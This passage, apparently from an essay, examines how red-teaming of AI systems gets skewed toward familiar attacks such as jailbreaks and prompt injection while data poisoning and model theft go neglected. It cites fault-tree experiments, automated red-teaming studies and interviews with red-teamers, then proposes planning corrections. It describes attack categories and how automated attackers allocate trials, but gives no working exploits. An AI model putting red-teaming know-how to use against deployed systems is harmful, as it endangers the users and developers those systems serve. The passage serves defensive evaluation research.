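The effect of specificity differed between kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. Success rates for physical harm and harm to autonomy fell steadily as instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, with a success rate of 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical danger, such as ricin, triggers refusals in heavily guarded models. A team that tests only the most notorious dangers could therefore find few failures and conclude that a model is safer than it is.

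The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers did not add or remove any from the original instructions. The averages imply that only two of the five sets of instructions contained examples and only two contained definitions, so something else about those sets could explain the differences.

The attackers were also language models, not people. A model may copy an example closely, or refuse to help after reading a definition of the harm, while a human tester might find the same definition useful. The main patterns held when a more capable commercial model replaced the original attacker, so they don't depend on one weak model. But the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not which attack classes the attacker neglected, so it doesn't show that giving people an example of a jailbreak makes them overlook data poisoning.

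The experiment shows that the choice of what to test can strongly affect the results. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. A manager who sees only the success rate could mistake a difference between instructions for a difference between models.

### What a threat list leaves out

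A plan usually includes a list of threats, and people tend not to notice what a list omits. The best evidence is the car-trouble experiment in *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). One group of 93 people saw the full fault tree, a diagram of possible causes, and two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named causes missing.

Slovic and colleagues report that people whose tree lacked the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief attributed 14.0% of failures to "other" instead of 46.8%. They attributed most of the difference to causes still listed on the tree. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

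Twenty-six people saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start that left out the battery, the fuel system and the engine. They attributed 22.7% of failures to "other" causes instead of 61.1%. Sixteen mechanics who saw a shortened tree attributed 21.5% to "other" instead of 44.1%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. A short threat list might similarly make a whole system seem safer.

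Suppose a team with a full list of threats would give 45 of its 100 red-teaming hours to poisoning, model theft, excessive permissions and other neglected problems. A colleague then shortens the list to jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and "other". If the team made an error as large as the first shortened-tree group's, "other" would receive about 13 hours instead of 45, and the named attacks would gain 32. The hours are invented, and nobody knows whether the error would be as large for threat lists.

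Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. A list might therefore exaggerate the importance of jailbreaks if it has separate entries for role-play, encoded and multi-message jailbreaks but only one for poisoning. Familiar attacks are the most likely to be split, because people know more varieties of them.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations for why people give too little weight to "other". It found that availability was a broad cause of this, so people seem to neglect missing causes mainly because they don't think of them. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to could worsen the neglect. That uncertainty could easily arise with AI attacks, since an injection that leaks a file fits under two headings.

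These results show that people's estimates depend on the diagram, but they don't show which diagram gives the most accurate estimates. Adding an obscure attack to a list might lead people to give it too much time. But a team can discuss and reject a listed attack, which it can't do with one nobody has thought of.

### When findings set the next budget

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly reported cases and found that several organisations used early findings to decide what to test next. They also describe testers with limited time who kept attacking the same risk area because harmful output was easy to produce there, which may have left harder areas untested.

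Allocating red-team hours by past findings can preserve the original ranking even if it was wrong. Suppose two attack classes each yield 0.1 findings an hour, and a team splits 100 hours 70 to 30 because one class is better known. On average, it will make 7 findings in the familiar class and 3 in the other. If it then divides each new block of 100 hours in proportion to the previous block's findings, the average split will stay at 70 to 30.

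The team made 7 findings in 70 hours of testing the familiar class and 3 in 30 hours of testing the other, so both classes yielded 0.1 findings per hour. If the team compares only the totals, it might think they confirm that the familiar class is more than twice as important.

If the yields differ, the budget moves towards the class with the higher yield. If the less familiar class yielded 0.2 findings an hour, the familiar class's share of the hours would fall to about 54% in the next budget and 37% in the one after, so the team would eventually correct its bad start. But it would then overcorrect, because nearly all the hours eventually go to the class with the higher yield, however small the difference. If practice raised the familiar class's yield to 0.12 while the other stayed at 0.1, the familiar class would receive about 94% of the hours after ten rounds.

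*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes the same problem in a model that sends police where earlier patrols found crime. The model eventually sent police only to the neighbourhood with the most crime. Giving crimes reported by the public the same weight as those found by patrols reduced the error but did not remove it. An AI developer could use reports from customers, or the public incident records that made up a quarter of OWASP's ranking. These would help less if people were more likely to notice and report famous attacks.

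Automated red-teaming can make such a loop much faster. *CART* (2026) describes a system that attacked a chatbot for 99 rounds across 12 categories of risk. It found no failures in the first 12 rounds and the first sign of weakness in round 13. From round 13 on, it spent 58 of 87 rounds (67%) on the two weakest categories. An equal split would have given them about 17%.

The system may have correctly identified the chatbot's weak points, but an early failure can also be luck. If every category had a 5% chance of failing in each round, there would be a 54% chance of finding nothing in the first 12 rounds (0.95¹²), and the category that failed first would be no weaker than the others.

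Still, choosing trials based on earlier findings can work much better than dividing them equally. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of choosing trials from a set of 824, with each failure weighted by its impact. With only 50 trials, the best adaptive method found 3.46 times as much impact-weighted failure as an equal split. With 700 trials, the adaptive methods found more than 99% of what was possible, compared with 81–82% for equal or random allocation. The advantage was greatest when testing time was scarce, as it usually is for red teams. But the results depend on the impact weights, so if a developer exaggerates the impact of famous attacks, an adaptive method will give those attacks more trials than an equal split would.

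### Reasons other than familiarity

Practitioners describe several reasons, other than easy recall, why red-team plans are full of familiar attacks. The idea that easy recall causes such plans is still an inference, so a plan like this doesn't prove that anyone overrates those attacks.

Testers may use whatever material is available. Of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, ten reused existing collections of test prompts. Two had few collections to choose from, and another chose one because earlier papers had used it, which made results easier to compare. Participants complained that many prompts in these collections were near-duplicates. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages rather than conversations. However, fifteen participants were PhD students, and the researchers had excluded work on security exploits, so the findings may not apply to security teams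 at companies.

Ready-made tools make some attacks easier to test. Microsoft's free red-teaming software, PyRIT, comes with several automated jailbreaking strategies, although users can add their own. But tools can't fully explain which attacks developers prioritize. In Ren and colleagues' study, 11 of the 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the tools available.

Customers and managers also limit red-teaming. Some of Ren's participants tested whatever the client asked for. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders should win. Another team exposed a flaw in a weather-prediction system that the defenders could not fix, and the team's managers ordered it to stop. Such pressure might favour well-known attacks with quick fixes, because attacks that reveal a design flaw can delay a product.

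Regulation can narrow testing further, even when no one misjudges a risk. One participant tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones. At a social media company, the red team discussed only the keywords assigned to it. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the aim was to be the second least compliant company on AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

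Testers' skills matter too. In Alvarado Garcia's study, participants trained in reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, tended to see red-teaming as a search for prompts that work. Two participants with a background in language processing saw it more as detecting offensive or contradictory text. None of the participants had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Majumdar and colleagues report that most company employees who do red-teaming have limited knowledge of fields such as linguistics, law and ethics.

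Finally, jailbreaks are easy to measure. A team can send a thousand prompts and report the share that succeeded, whereas a realistic test of data poisoning may require training a model. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism that jailbreak researchers pursue small gains in success rates instead of studying the harm that follows. They also note that researchers often don't consider whether a web search would turn up the same forbidden information.

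Some of these explanations may involve familiarity indirectly. Customers ask about attacks they have heard of, and programmers build tools for attacks that many people want to test. But the remedy is different, because teaching the red team about the availability heuristic won't change the plan if a contract requires jailbreak testing.

Companies could separate the effects of testers' judgement from those of these constraints by asking testers privately how they would spend 100 hours with no client, regulator or shortage of tools. If the private plans were much more varied than the real one, the constraints would be mainly responsible for its narrowness. If they were equally narrow, the testers' judgement or skills would be a more likely cause. The interviews support the organisational explanations better, but 39 people in two studies are too few to establish how much each factor contributes.

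### Corrections and the evidence for them

Telling people to avoid the bias is unlikely to be enough, since Lichtenstein and colleagues found that such instructions did not improve estimates of deaths. Changing the red-teaming procedure is more promising. Researchers have tested two changes on AI systems, but only with automated methods: weighting findings by harm, and combining exploration with attention to known weaknesses. The other changes are supported by statistical reasoning, expert advice or research outside security.

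A team should first write a full list of attack classes, at a similar level of detail, before anyone recalls an incident. The evidence for this comes from the car experiments. The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues lists questions for planning an exercise, including why the team prioritized one vulnerability over others, but it does not test whether answering them improves plans. The list of attack classes should also distinguish attacks the team tested without success from those it never tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, failing to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low, particularly if testers had little time or access.

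Team members should then estimate the risks independently before discussing them. If four people make unrelated errors of similar size, averaging their estimates halves the typical error. If they hear one another's views first and their errors become correlated at 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only about 8%. These figures come from a statistical calculation, not from studies of red teams, and averaging can't remove a bias that all four acquired by reading the same news.

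The estimates should include separate scores for likelihood, harm and the value of further testing. Security specialists don't necessarily assess risks this way. In *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk*, Oltramari and Kott (2018) examined 34 descriptions of specific risks on a website used by security professionals. None estimated the likelihood or size of the final harm, while 78% described a weakness and a way to exploit it. Oltramari and Kott also cite research suggesting that experts who do compare threats rely more on probability than on consequences, which could favour well-known threats over more dangerous new ones.

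AI companies may not use separate scores either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one provider's framework implicitly prioritised severe harms but showed no sign of scoring severity or probability. The framework also had no procedure for using red-team findings to update its risk assessment. Sinha and colleagues recommend structured threat modelling, or systematically working out who might attack, how, and with what result.

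Research outside security suggests that breaking a difficult judgement into parts can improve it. But Oltramari and Kott cite an objection by Cox (2008) that multiplying probability by harm does not account for attackers learning and adapting. The score for the value of testing should therefore allow for attackers who switch to a similar weakness, and the team should revise its likelihood estimates after every major fix. Cox's objection is a good reason to distrust precise scores, but a single overall ranking has the same problem and makes it harder to see.

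Teams should also record findings per hour, weighted by harm. They should count forty wordings of the same jailbreak as one finding, or the easiest attack to vary will look the most productive. Rates based on only a few findings are still very uncertain. Three findings in 30 hours average 0.1 an hour, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.29. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* supports weighting by impact, but nobody appears to have tested whether human red teams plan better when they see findings per hour.

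Finally, a team should reserve some time for attacks it has hardly tested, but the amount matters. *RedTWIZ* (2025) compared ways for an automated attacker to divide conversations among categories of malicious request. An equal split had the lowest success rate. The highest, 87.5%, came from a rule that began with broad coverage and then concentrated on the categories that had worked best. Another rule explored so much that it ended up close to an equal split. These results measure successful attacks rather than harm prevented, so they can't show how much time a company should reserve.

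The reserve also has to be large enough for the team to find something. Suppose a team splits 20 hours equally among four neglected classes, each of which would yield an average of one finding every 10 hours. Each class has a 61% chance of yielding nothing in its five hours, and the team may wrongly conclude that it is safe. If the team spends all 20 hours on one class, that chance falls to 14%. The team would learn more by spending the whole reserve on one neglected class each round and choosing a different one for the next.
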